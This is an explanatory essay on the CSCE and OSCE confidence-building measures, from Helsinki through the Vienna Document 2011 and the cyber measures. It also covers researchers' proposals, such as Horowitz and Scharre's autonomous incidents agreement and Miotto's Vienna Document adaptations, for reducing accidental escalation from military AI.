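# Proposals to apply CSCE and OSCE confidence-building measures to military AI

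## What are confidence-building measures, and which ones did the CSCE and OSCE create?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step by which states share information, give notice of planned military activities, or keep a line of communication open for incidents, so that they don't go to war by misreading each other's intentions. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed CBMs for military uses of artificial intelligence, including autonomous systems, which carry out a task without human intervention once someone has activated them. Some of these researchers model their proposals on rules that European and North American states negotiated during and after the Cold War. The states negotiated these rules first in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which opened in 1973, and later in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the 57-state body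 that the conference became in 1995. Other researchers, including Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draw more on a 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement.

CBMs address inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows through accident or misreading, without a decision to fight. The OSCE secretariat, in *Counting weapons, building peace* (2026), gives the example of a large NATO exercise in 1983. Soviet officials thought it might be cover for a nuclear first strike, so they raised alert levels and mobilised units, though neither side sought a confrontation.

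Arms control differs from CBMs because it limits the weapons themselves. The OSCE's *Key documents* page lists the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe beside the organisation's CBMs, but the treaty is an arms control agreement. It set legally binding ceilings on the main kinds of heavy equipment, and its parties destroyed about 50,000 weapon systems in the early years. CBMs usually don't limit the size of armies, so a state could double its tank force and still comply with nearly all of them if it reported the new tanks. *Back to the Future?* (Schaller, 2018) describes CBMs as a tool for calming a crisis before it becomes an open military confrontation.

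Marie-France Desjardins sorts CBMs into four kinds: sharing information, allowing inspection and observation, agreeing on "rules of the road" for forces that meet, and limiting the readiness of forces. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the classic example of rules of the road. The CSCE and OSCE measures mostly involve information-sharing, inspection and observation, with a few limits on very large exercises. Since the 1980s, the participating States have called their military CBMs confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs).

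### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In August 1975 thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, adopted *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the concluding text of the CSCE. Much of its security section covers principles such as the inviolability of frontiers, but a short document within it deals with confidence-building measures. The states agreed that these measures should reduce the risk of war and the chance that one state would misread what another's forces were doing. They were particularly worried that an army might assemble for an exercise and then attack.

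The central measure was advance notice of major manoeuvres. A state planning one with more than 25,000 troops would tell the others at least 21 days before it began, or as early as possible if it arranged the manoeuvre at shorter notice. There was no threshold for tanks or other equipment. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, needed to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontier with another European participant. All of this was voluntary, and each host decided whether to invite observers, how many to invite, and what they could see.

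Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who once headed the military side of his country's mission to the OSCE, reviewed these early measures in an article for the organisation. He writes that states announced 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and that observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions. He calls the practice limited and selective. Participants at a follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ended in 1983, therefore set stricter terms for the next round. The new measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding and open to verification by other states, through inspection or other means. A politically binding measure commits governments to each other, but it is not a treaty and no court can enforce it.

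The outcome was the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), in force from January 1987. It made notification mandatory and lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, where these formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments under a single operational command. Amphibious landings and parachute drops had to be notified if they involved at least 3,000 troops. The notice period doubled to 42 days. The new rules covered the whole of Europe with its adjoining seas and air space, so the 250-kilometre strip no longer applied.

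Observation also became compulsory. A host had to invite every other participating State once an exercise reached 17,000 troops (Richter's figure), or 5,000 for a landing or a parachute assault. States had to exchange calendars of the next year's notifiable exercises by 15 November each year. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar listed it, or one with more than 75,000 unless it had told the others by 15 November two years before the exercise.

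The most novel measure was inspection on demand. Any state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it, and the other had to agree. A dispute over whether the request was justified could not delay the inspection. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country. Inspectors could survey the area from the ground and the air, but they had no right to enter sensitive sites or military vehicles, ships or aircraft.

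### The Vienna Document

The CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), the first Vienna Document, added yearly reports on states' forces and equipment to the Stockholm measures on military activities. The states reissued the text in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 1999 edition added a chapter on regional measures, which lets neighbours agree on lower thresholds among themselves, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The current edition took effect on 1 December 2011 and ended what the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* describes as an 11-year deadlock over modernising the document.

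The Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body in Vienna that negotiates and oversees the military measures, works by consensus, so a single participating State can block any change. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. The measures apply in Europe and, since the Soviet Union broke up, in the Central Asian republics. They do not apply in North America, so exercises in Texas, for example, are not covered.

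The other measures build on the annual exchange of military information. Its clauses are nearly the same in the 2011 edition as in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999). By 15 December each state sends all the others a description of its land and air forces, valid from 1 January. The description covers each level of command down to the brigade or regiment for land forces, and the wing or air regiment for air forces. For a land unit it includes the location of the peacetime headquarters, the authorised number of personnel, and the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, helicopters, vehicle-mounted anti-tank missile launchers, artillery pieces of 100 millimetres or more, and bridge-laying vehicles. States also list the major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, by type and quantity. A state must also report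 any plan to reinforce an active combat unit by more than 1,000 troops for more than 21 days, normally at least 42 days in advance.

States also exchange information on defence planning, which concerns their intentions more than their holdings. Within three months of approving a military budget, a state sends the others a written statement on its doctrine, personnel policy, training programmes and procurement plans. The statement also covers past spending and, where figures are available, estimates for up to five years. The others have two months to ask questions, which the state must make every effort to answer fully, though under the OSCE text such exchanges are "informational only".

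The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon system in the zone must not only report it but also demonstrate it to representatives of all the other states within a year of the start of deployment. This duty applies only to listed categories of equipment. Schaller points out that the document does not cover drones, or naval forces apart from the landings already mentioned.

Two procedures cover unscheduled events. A state that sees unusual and militarily significant troop movements outside their normal peacetime locations may ask the state responsible for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the requesting state may call a meeting with the other, again within 48 hours, and either may then ask for a meeting of all participating States. The chairing country circulates a report. For hazardous incidents, such as a stray missile or a collision,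 each state names a point of contact, and the state whose forces were involved should quickly report and clarify what happened so that others do not mistake an accident for an attack.

The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document* (2021) describes two forms of on-site verification, inspections and evaluation visits. In an inspection, a team checks an area to establish whether a military activity is going on there and for what purpose. In an evaluation visit, a team goes to a unit's base and compares the troops and equipment there with the figures in the annual exchange. Each state must accept three inspections a year, a quota unchanged since Stockholm. It must also accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to 15 visits, so a state with 130 units must accept three. The teams are unarmed, with at most four people for an inspection and three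 for an evaluation visit.

The OSCE Communications Network links governments directly and securely, and they use it to send notifications, requests and replies. According to the OSCE secretariat, governments can also use it to clarify their intentions before an ambiguous event turns into a crisis.

### One exercise under the rules

Suppose that a participating State plans an exercise with 14,000 troops and 280 battle tanks in one division under a single command. The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document requires notification when an exercise involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. This exercise exceeds the thresholds for troops and tanks, either of which would be enough to require notification.

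The state must first list the exercise in its annual calendar by 15 November, seven months before the exercise starts. The entry gives the purpose, area, expected number of troops and a 14-day window for the start. By 4 May, 42 days before the exercise starts, the state must formally notify all 56 other participating States. The notification contains the name and purpose of the exercise, the level of command, the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters, the expected aircraft sorties, the coordinates of the area and the dates of each phase.

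Observation becomes compulsory at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, with further thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery. The host of an activity involving 14,000 troops, for example, must invite up to two observers from every participating State, for a possible total of 112. Governments have 21 days to reply. The host briefs the observers daily with maps, takes them to see the main combat units and lets them talk to commanders and soldiers where possible. These visits derive from a 1986 CSCE text, in which their stated aim is to let observers confirm that the activity is "non-threatening in character" and matches its notification.

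If the neighbour still suspects that 30,000 troops are in the woods rather than 14,000, it can request an inspection. The host must answer within 24 hours of the request and let the inspectors into the country within 36. The inspectors have 48 hours in the area, can split into two groups, and can ask to fly over it in a helicopter or an aeroplane. Their report goes to all participating States. The host may refuse an inspection only if it has used up its quota or if *force majeure* makes the visit impossible. If the troops stay in the field after the announced end of the exercise, the neighbour can use the 48-hour procedure for unusual activities.

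The state would not have had to notify the others if the exercise had involved 8,000 troops, 200 tanks, and other equipment below the thresholds. Nor would it have had to notify them of two exercises of that size held at the same time under separate commands, a gap that Schaller wants to close. If the commanders had given their own troops no warning, the state would have had to notify the others only when the exercise began, and to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The rules also limit each state to one exercise with over 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any three calendar years.

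### The cyber measures

In the 2010s the participating States extended confidence-building measures to information and communication technologies, where there are no military units to count. They adopted eleven measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. According to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, the sixteen measures are non-binding, though all 57 states have made a political commitment to adhere to them. The concern behind them is similar to the one behind the Helsinki measures. Events in cyberspace are often ambiguous, and a government that misreads one may respond to an attack that never happened.

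The 2013 measures are mainly about transparency. States share their national views on cyber threats, describe their strategies and the bodies responsible for them, name a contact point for incidents, and exchange lists of the terms they use, because one government's "information security" may be broader than another's "cybersecurity". They also hold consultations to reduce the risk of misperception, and their experts meet regularly in an OSCE working group. The 2016 measures lean towards practical co-operation through workshops, protected communication channels, partnerships with companies and universities, the protection of critical infrastructure, and the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities. In an OSCE press release, Daniel Baer, the American diplomat who chaired the working group, gave the example of jointly handling attacks on infrastructure that several states depend on.

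The word "voluntarily" recurs throughout the OSCE (2016) decision that brings all sixteen measures together. Under the first measure, the state providing information also decides how much to provide. The measures set no thresholds, deadlines or quotas like those of the Vienna Document, and they provide for no inspections.

The decision gives no reason for leaving out inspection, but the omission is unsurprising because an inspector would have nothing to check against. An inspector under the Vienna Document compares a declared number with objects in a known place, whereas the cyber measures do not require states to declare offensive tools or the units that use them. Such a declaration would be hard to verify anyway, because code can sit on any machine, copies easily, and may lose its military value once an opponent has seen it. Politics probably mattered too. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2016)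 listed the measures' voluntary nature among the main elements of Russia's approach that the text took into account, and the consensus rule meant that no compulsory version could have passed without Russia.

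## What do Horowitz, Scharre and other researchers propose for military AI?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) set out thirteen possible CBMs for military AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They present the measures as preliminary ideas for others to examine, without advocating any. They borrow Desjardins's four kinds of CBM, but their main historical models are maritime. They mention Helsinki only briefly, as the place where states formalised a concept that the United States and the Soviet Union had already tried with the 1963 hotline between their leaders and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

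### The risks

Horowitz and Scharre think talk of an AI arms race is overblown. In their view, militaries are adopting AI much as they adopted computers, and nobody can reasonably expect them to give it up. They are concerned about how militaries adopt it.

Machine-learning systems are brittle. They can do well in trials and then fail badly when conditions differ from their training data. There is hardly any training data for some of the most important events, such as a nuclear attack. Brittleness is especially dangerous in a crisis. A human officer can act on an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but according to Horowitz and Scharre, the most advanced AI of 2021 could not follow guidance that broad. Language models have since become much better at following loosely worded instructions, but a model that does this well in ordinary work may still misjudge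 a standoff unlike anything in its training data.

A government that expects its rival to field a new system soon may cut short its own test and evaluation. The rival may do the same, leaving both with unsafe weapons. Horowitz and Scharre call this a race to the bottom on safety, and suggest that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

Commanders may also be unable to recall a machine. Militaries want autonomous vehicles partly because they can keep operating when the radio link fails. But a vehicle without a link cannot receive an order to stop, so it might keep fighting after a ceasefire. Human forces have done this too, as when British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because news that negotiators had signed a peace treaty had not yet reached them.

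The last risk is that autonomy makes it harder to judge intent. If an autonomous boat fires on a ship, the ship's government must guess whether the other side's leaders ordered the shot, the software followed a rule nobody had thought through, or something broke. Governments already face some of this doubt when a human commander opens fire.

### The measures and their drawbacks

The simplest measure is for a government to publish principles for its own use of AI, as the US Defense Department did in 2020. Officials who want more caution can cite the principles in internal arguments, and other governments may copy them. But if the government's conduct clearly contradicts its principles, it loses credibility and may discredit the norm. Several states could go further and write a joint code of conduct. Negotiators might disagree over details, or governments might set up rival forums, as Horowitz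 and Scharre think they have for cyber rules. A state that held back a weapon because it trusted the code would also be vulnerable if another state cheated.

Academics from different countries are already holding talks, known as Track II dialogues. These carry little risk because they commit no government to anything, but that also limits what they can achieve. Direct talks between militaries could do more. Officers could ask privately, without pressure to look tough in public, what an autonomous vehicle is doing in a disputed area or how far a rival has automated its nuclear forces. But such talks are hardest to hold when the two sides distrust each other and need them most.

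Four measures deal with testing and safety. Leaders could publicly stress the importance of testing, publish a description of their testing procedures, agree on international standards, or support joint civilian research on AI safety. The US military already promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons without releasing the reviews, and Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar approach to testing.

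The last three of these measures involve the same trade-off. A military that learns to test its AI properly is less likely to start a crisis by accident, but its weapons will also work better in a war. Each government therefore has to decide whether it fears a rival's AI more when it is unreliable or when it works well. Horowitz and Scharre do not settle this question. They suggest that states share how they organise their testing, but not their technical methods. This would give rivals less help with their weapons, but would probably also prevent fewer accidental crises, since a military that tests badly may need the methods that others withhold.

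States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal to show how autonomous they are. However, a mark could be false, and observers could not check it by looking at the system, as they can when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, because software isn't visible. Levels of autonomy are also hard to define, particularly for a system that switches between modes, and even trained operators have misunderstood their own machines, sometimes with fatal results. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

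Another option is to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two states claim. Escalation is most likely in disputed areas, but a government may fear that keeping its drones out of them would weaken its claim. Such a ban would work best where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have procedures for avoiding clashes.

Two measures concern nuclear weapons. Under the first, nuclear powers would agree that only a human may decide to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically after an attack has killed the leadership. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, Perimeter. But leaders who are sure of retaliation even after their own deaths may have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. A state that fears an attack on its leadership might therefore refuse to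 sign, or sign and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think that cheating would do the others little harm, because most signatories would want human control for their own reasons.

Nuclear powers could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other craft that return to base. Missiles and torpedoes, which travel one way, would still be allowed. A crew can physically stop a launch if software fails or a hacker breaks in. But an uncrewed craft can stay in the air or at sea for very long periods, and some states may see that as a way to protect their arsenal from a first strike. Russian officers have raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a craft, and they thought this would make a ban easier to agree on.

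### An autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz and Scharre give the most space to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled mainly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces regularly harassed each other at sea. The Federation of American Scientists describes aircraft passing close to one another, ships bumping, and threatening movements by ships and aircraft. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, US Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

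The agreement required ships to take steps to avoid collisions, to stay out of the other side's formations and to avoid manoeuvres in heavy sea traffic. Surveillance ships had to keep a safe distance from the vessels they were watching. The two navies also agreed on ways to communicate about submarines and ship movements, and to consult regularly. The model spread, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve allies, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

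Horowitz and Scharre refer to the "perceived success" of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement, but Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". American and Russian delegations toasted its fortieth anniversary in 2012. In May 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) told readers not to expect a similar celebration of the fiftieth.

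The rules might carry over because a warship far from headquarters poses much the same problem as an autonomous boat. Both are armed and may act without new orders, and other navies cannot see the orders or software that guide them. States have dealt with this problem for centuries. Prize law, which began in the twelfth century, governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves, how captains could seize cargo and what they owed the crews.

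The new agreement would set similar rules of the road for autonomous systems, mainly in the air and at sea. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult each other about problems, perhaps over a hotline. The agreement need not be legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think states should write it down so that everyone knows what to expect.

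Suppose two states claim the same reef and one sends an autonomous patrol boat there. That state would first notify the other's navy. The rules might require the boat to keep a set distance from other ships and never fire first, and the other navy could observe whether it complied. If the boat cut across a frigate's bow, officers could call their counterparts and ask whether anyone had ordered the maneuver.

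Under this agreement, the other navy can check compliance by watching how the boat behaves, without seeing any code. Outsiders normally cannot inspect an autonomous weapon's programming, which is a major obstacle to verifying an arms control treaty. But the other navy can see that the boat broke a rule without learning whether anyone meant it to, so the agreement would also need the hotline. Even a hundred uneventful encounters are weak evidence about the next one if the conditions are new to the software.

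Ideally, a state that broke the rules would harm itself. For example, the law of war requires armies to accept surrender, and an army that refuses gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could even act first on its own, by announcing that its autonomous ships will return fire. If every state adopted this policy and programmed its systems never to shoot first, the result could be stable. They compare such an announcement to a driver telling others which side of the road they will drive on.

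Submarines show how such rules can fail. Prize law required an attacker to look after a merchant ship's crew, but a submarine could do that only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack. Submarines were also highly effective against shipping, so the incentive to break the rules was too strong. The rules did not adapt, and the First World War brought unrestricted submarine warfare. States would have a similar incentive to break a rule against shooting first if the side that fired first in a clash between drones usually won.

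Horowitz and Scharre found some Chinese interest in CBMs for military AI. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for US–Chinese CBMs that would cover military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. The two countries already have agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, though incidents have continued.

### What other researchers add

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that Cold War confidence-building measures were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to current conditions. They added that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until it has been used in combat, and that dialogue may help them learn this sooner and at less risk.

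In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) proposes that researchers map the risks before anyone designs measures. They would first identify why a system might fail, for example through hacking, brittle algorithms or poor teamwork between people and machines, and then what the failure would lead to. An error in mission planning may cause no friction between states, whereas a drone that strays across a border during a period of tension could have grave consequences. States could then choose narrow measures for the worst cases, such as nuclear operations, and add others later.

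*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) contains the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The workshop covered foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Private companies build most of these models, so the participants looked for measures that companies as well as governments could carry out. They discussed crisis hotlines, a shared record of incidents, labels that identify AI-generated content, joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses, table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

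They also proposed system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limitations and safety test results. Cards for military models should also cover the risk that users rely on the model too much, which could help outsiders interpret an accident. However, a rival has reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do, and outsiders often cannot access the model to check. Hotlines can also fail if the other side does not answer, as when China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States.

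Shoker and colleagues are more hopeful than Horowitz and Scharre about sharing safety work. They argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can co-operate on the first and restrict the second. This is convincing for a chatbot, which becomes safer but not more powerful when its developer trains it to refuse questions about bomb-making. It is less convincing for weapons, because a targeting system that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more effective, so the test-and-evaluation dilemma remains.

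At a workshop in May 2024, government delegates from every UN regional group scored some of these ideas. They rated ten suggested measures, some in two versions, from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas describes the workshop in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a later UNIDIR report with the same main title. The table gives the average scores for six of the options.

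| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

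The delegates found it easiest to accept a step that each state can take alone. They expected the most from agreed principles for high-risk uses, which would commit them to something. Sharing test practices scored well despite the dilemma, perhaps because it was voluntary and each state could choose what to reveal. Puscas suspects that some states gave lower scores to the code of conduct because they want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and see the code as a distraction from it. The differences in scores are small, and the sample does not represent all UN members.

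In the 2026 article, Horowitz, who served in the US Defense Department from 2022 to 2024, links CBMs to how much people trust the technology. When a technology is new, users tend to trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. After some failures they may trust it too little, and only experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do. The early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. He also expects nuclear states that are confident of surviving a first strike to take fewer risks with AI. This is a problem for CBMs, because the states most tempted to automate retaliation are also the least likely to promise human control.

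He returns to the autonomous incidents agreement, saying that it would work best in peacetime and that outsiders would never be certain how autonomous a given system was. He still thinks it would be useful, because a state whose software has caused an accident will find it hard to convince others that it was an accident. For the testing dilemma, he suggests technology that improves safety without improving capability, modelled on permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

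### What governments have taken up

Governments have mostly adopted the least demanding measures. NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. In February 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding norms that Horowitz counts as an existing confidence-building measure. Sixty countries, not including Russia or China, have endorsed it.

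The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague with South Korea. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty governments backed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the summit's final declaration. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. None of these steps created a system for notifying other states of deployments or handling incidents. In spring 2026, Horowitz was still describing the autonomous incidents agreement as something states might negotiate.

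Human control of nuclear weapons is the only area where Washington and Beijing have agreed on a specific limit. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain took a similar position with the United States in 2022. The US–Chinese statement provides no way to verify compliance, and it probably required little of either government, since neither was known to want an automatic launch system. Russia, which inherited Perimeter and is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is not among the four nuclear powers that Horowitz lists as having made such a commitment.

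## How would OSCE measures be applied to military AI?

Russia has not endorsed the American declaration on military AI, but Russia and the United States both belong to the OSCE, and three researchers have proposed ways to use the organisation for confidence-building on military AI. The most detailed proposal is *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicolò Miotto, published in the series OSCE Insights. Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

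He wants states to borrow from the Vienna Document without waiting for an amendment. Russia's war against Ukraine has eroded the trust needed to negotiate an update covering AI, so he thinks one is unlikely any time soon. Participating States would instead voluntarily add AI to their existing exchanges and discussions, and states elsewhere could set up similar arrangements. This avoids the consensus rule, since a government can disclose more about its own forces without other states' agreement, but no government would have to disclose anything.

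### From software to equipment

Miotto divides the measures other researchers have suggested into those that deal with software faults, such as system cards, and those that deal with relations between states, such as hotlines. He expects rivals to refuse most of the software measures. A state with an advanced system will not tell an adversary about the system's limitations or biases, because that would show where its forces are weak. Research on cyber measures similarly indicates that states that distrust each other are unlikely to let each other watch their cyber exercises.

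Another obstacle is that researchers are unsure whether anyone can test military AI well enough to show that it will behave as its designers intended. Even if a state opened its code to foreign inspectors, they might not know what to conclude from it.

He proposes applying the measures to the equipment that carries the software, and to the reasons for deploying that equipment, without requiring states to disclose the software itself. For example, a state might send a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. He argues that its neighbours may care less about how well the navigation works than about why the drone is there and whether it signals a change in military posture. The state can answer both questions without showing anyone its code.

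He finds some encouragement in the cyber field, where researchers expect even unfriendly states to exchange information on their doctrines and how they organise their cyber forces. He calls the OSCE's sixteen cyber measures a successful model. This is modest evidence, because the adoption of those voluntary measures shows that rivals will agree to exchange information but not how much they will reveal.

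The argument is convincing for a surveillance drone, where the purpose is the main unknown, but weaker for a weapon whose danger depends on its software. Two armoured vehicles may look identical and differ only in whether they can open fire without an order, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. A neighbouring state that knew the vehicle's hardware and the official reason for sending it would still have to guess whether it could fire on its own.

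Miotto also limits his subject to AI in the kinds of equipment that the Vienna Document covers, such as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft. This excludes warships and nuclear command, control and communications systems, and therefore two of Horowitz and Scharre's main worries, armed autonomous boats in disputed waters and automated nuclear launch. He covers only "narrow" AI, meaning programs that perform separate tasks such as recognising objects in images. This definition suits a navigation system better than the general-purpose models that can now do many kinds of work.

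His own examples are mostly drones, which according to Schaller also fall outside the document. The gap would matter for the yearly reports on equipment, but less for accidents, because the procedure for hazardous incidents is general.

### The provisions and their AI versions

Miotto makes seven recommendations, drawn mainly from the document's chapters on defence planning, risk reduction and military contacts. He thinks these chapters have had too little attention compared with the annual exchange of military information. The table combines some of his recommendations.

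| Vienna Document provision | Miotto's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information on defence planning | Add AI budgets, research and development, AI-equipped weapons, and doctrines for using them |
| High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar | Discuss this information and the effect of AI on doctrine and the structure of forces |
| Reporting and clarifying hazardous incidents | Use the existing contact points when the incident involves AI |
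| Discussion of incidents in the Forum for Security Co-operation and at a yearly review meeting | Discuss what different malfunctions could lead to and how to avoid escalation |
| OSCE Communications Network | Share records of AI incidents, with the location, the type of equipment and what happened |
| Demonstration of new types of major weapon systems | Show what AI adds to a new weapon, then discuss the results |

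The defence-planning exchange would need the least change, since it already covers procurement and research. It would be hard to decide what counts as AI spending, because the price of a tank may include the cost of a targeting program. A rough figure could still help, because Miotto is worried that states competing to develop military AI have to guess how much the others are investing.

The doctrine seminar brings together chiefs of defence, other senior officers, diplomats and academics, who could explain what a new doctrine means in practice. But it is held only every five years, according to the OSCE's announcement of the eighth seminar, and an army could adopt and replace several generations of AI in that time. The yearly review meeting, where states assess how they have carried out the document, would be better suited to such fast-changing technology.

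For the demonstrations, Miotto imagines a state showing an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and adjusts it on the way. Officers would explain what the older model could not do, without having to reveal the algorithm or its training data. He thinks states may be willing to do this, even in front of adversaries, because it lets them show off their progress.

That motive limits what visitors would learn, because the host chooses the ground and the conditions and can show the vehicle where it performs well. Brittle systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, so visitors could learn what an army uses AI for, but not how reliable it is. Miotto does not say whether an old tank with new software counts as a new type of weapon. If it doesn't, an army could add AI to its whole fleet without demonstrating anything.

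He sets aside the chapter on observing military activities because states would probably find it particularly sensitive and intrusive. This makes his package easier to accept, but observers who watched an AI system for several days might see mistakes that would be easier to hide in a short display. None of his recommendations uses the document's inspections either, so other states would largely have to rely on what a government says about its own AI. He does cite research suggesting that friendly states might accept notice and observation of cyber exercises, and they could presumably try the same with AI.

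### A drone over the border

Miotto's main example is a drone that flies into a rival neighbour's airspace because its AI navigation fails. The neighbour could mistake the flight for a hostile act. The Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents would then work roughly as follows.

The state that owns the drone alerts its neighbour through the contact points that each government has already named for such incidents. It reports that the drone is off course, what seems to have failed, and that nobody ordered it across the border. Miotto wants the contact points to pass on both technical and political information, because the neighbour needs to understand what the machine did and what the government intended.

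The neighbour can request clarification too. It may well be the first to notice, because the owner may not know where an autonomous drone is once the drone has lost its radio link. The neighbour might ask what the drone was carrying, whether others of the same type are flying nearby, and whether the owner has grounded them.

After the immediate danger has passed, the states would share a record of the incident over the Communications Network. It would give the location, the type of drone and what happened, in this case an infringement of airspace. The Forum for Security Co-operation or the yearly review meeting could then discuss the incident. Miotto hopes that such discussions would also cover the wider risks of malfunctioning AI, and a state with similar drones might learn that it should check them.

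The explanation is the weak point because the neighbour could not check it while the software stays closed. A government that had sent the drone on purpose, for instance to test the neighbour's radar, would give the same account. Shared records might help a little over time, since a state would gain some credibility by promptly reporting faults nobody else had noticed and lose it if its drones kept straying over the same air base. A slow message might also come too late to save the drone, because an air-defence crew may have only minutes to decide whether to fire, but it could still discourage retaliation.

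Even so, participating States could use this part of the plan soonest, because the contact points already exist and the procedure applies whether a pilot or a program was flying the aircraft. But it applies only after something has gone wrong, unlike the autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre propose.

### Two proposals from January 2022

Two earlier proposals appeared in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, Anna Nadibaidze (2022), then a doctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, calls for an OSCE political declaration on human control over weapons. Nadibaidze wrote the essay for a competition that the OSCE ran with several institutes, including one in Moscow. Miotto, another of the three finalists, wrote about using blockchain to help control ammunition (OSCE,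 *From AI to blockchain*, 2021).

Nadibaidze argues that the debate over future "killer robots" distracts governments from autonomy already in use. Many participating States have air-defence systems that partly automate finding and attacking targets, which leaves operators less control over each decision. No international rule limits this automation, so armies are changing what counts as normal by using these systems.

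She is also concerned that governments mean different things by human control. France, Russia and Britain all said that humans must keep control of weapons, but France ruled out only "fully" autonomous weapons. Britain defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", a much more demanding test than most governments used. Russia wanted a definition that also protected states' defence interests. One government could therefore build a weapon it considered under human control, while another saw it as a lethal autonomous system and felt it had to keep up.

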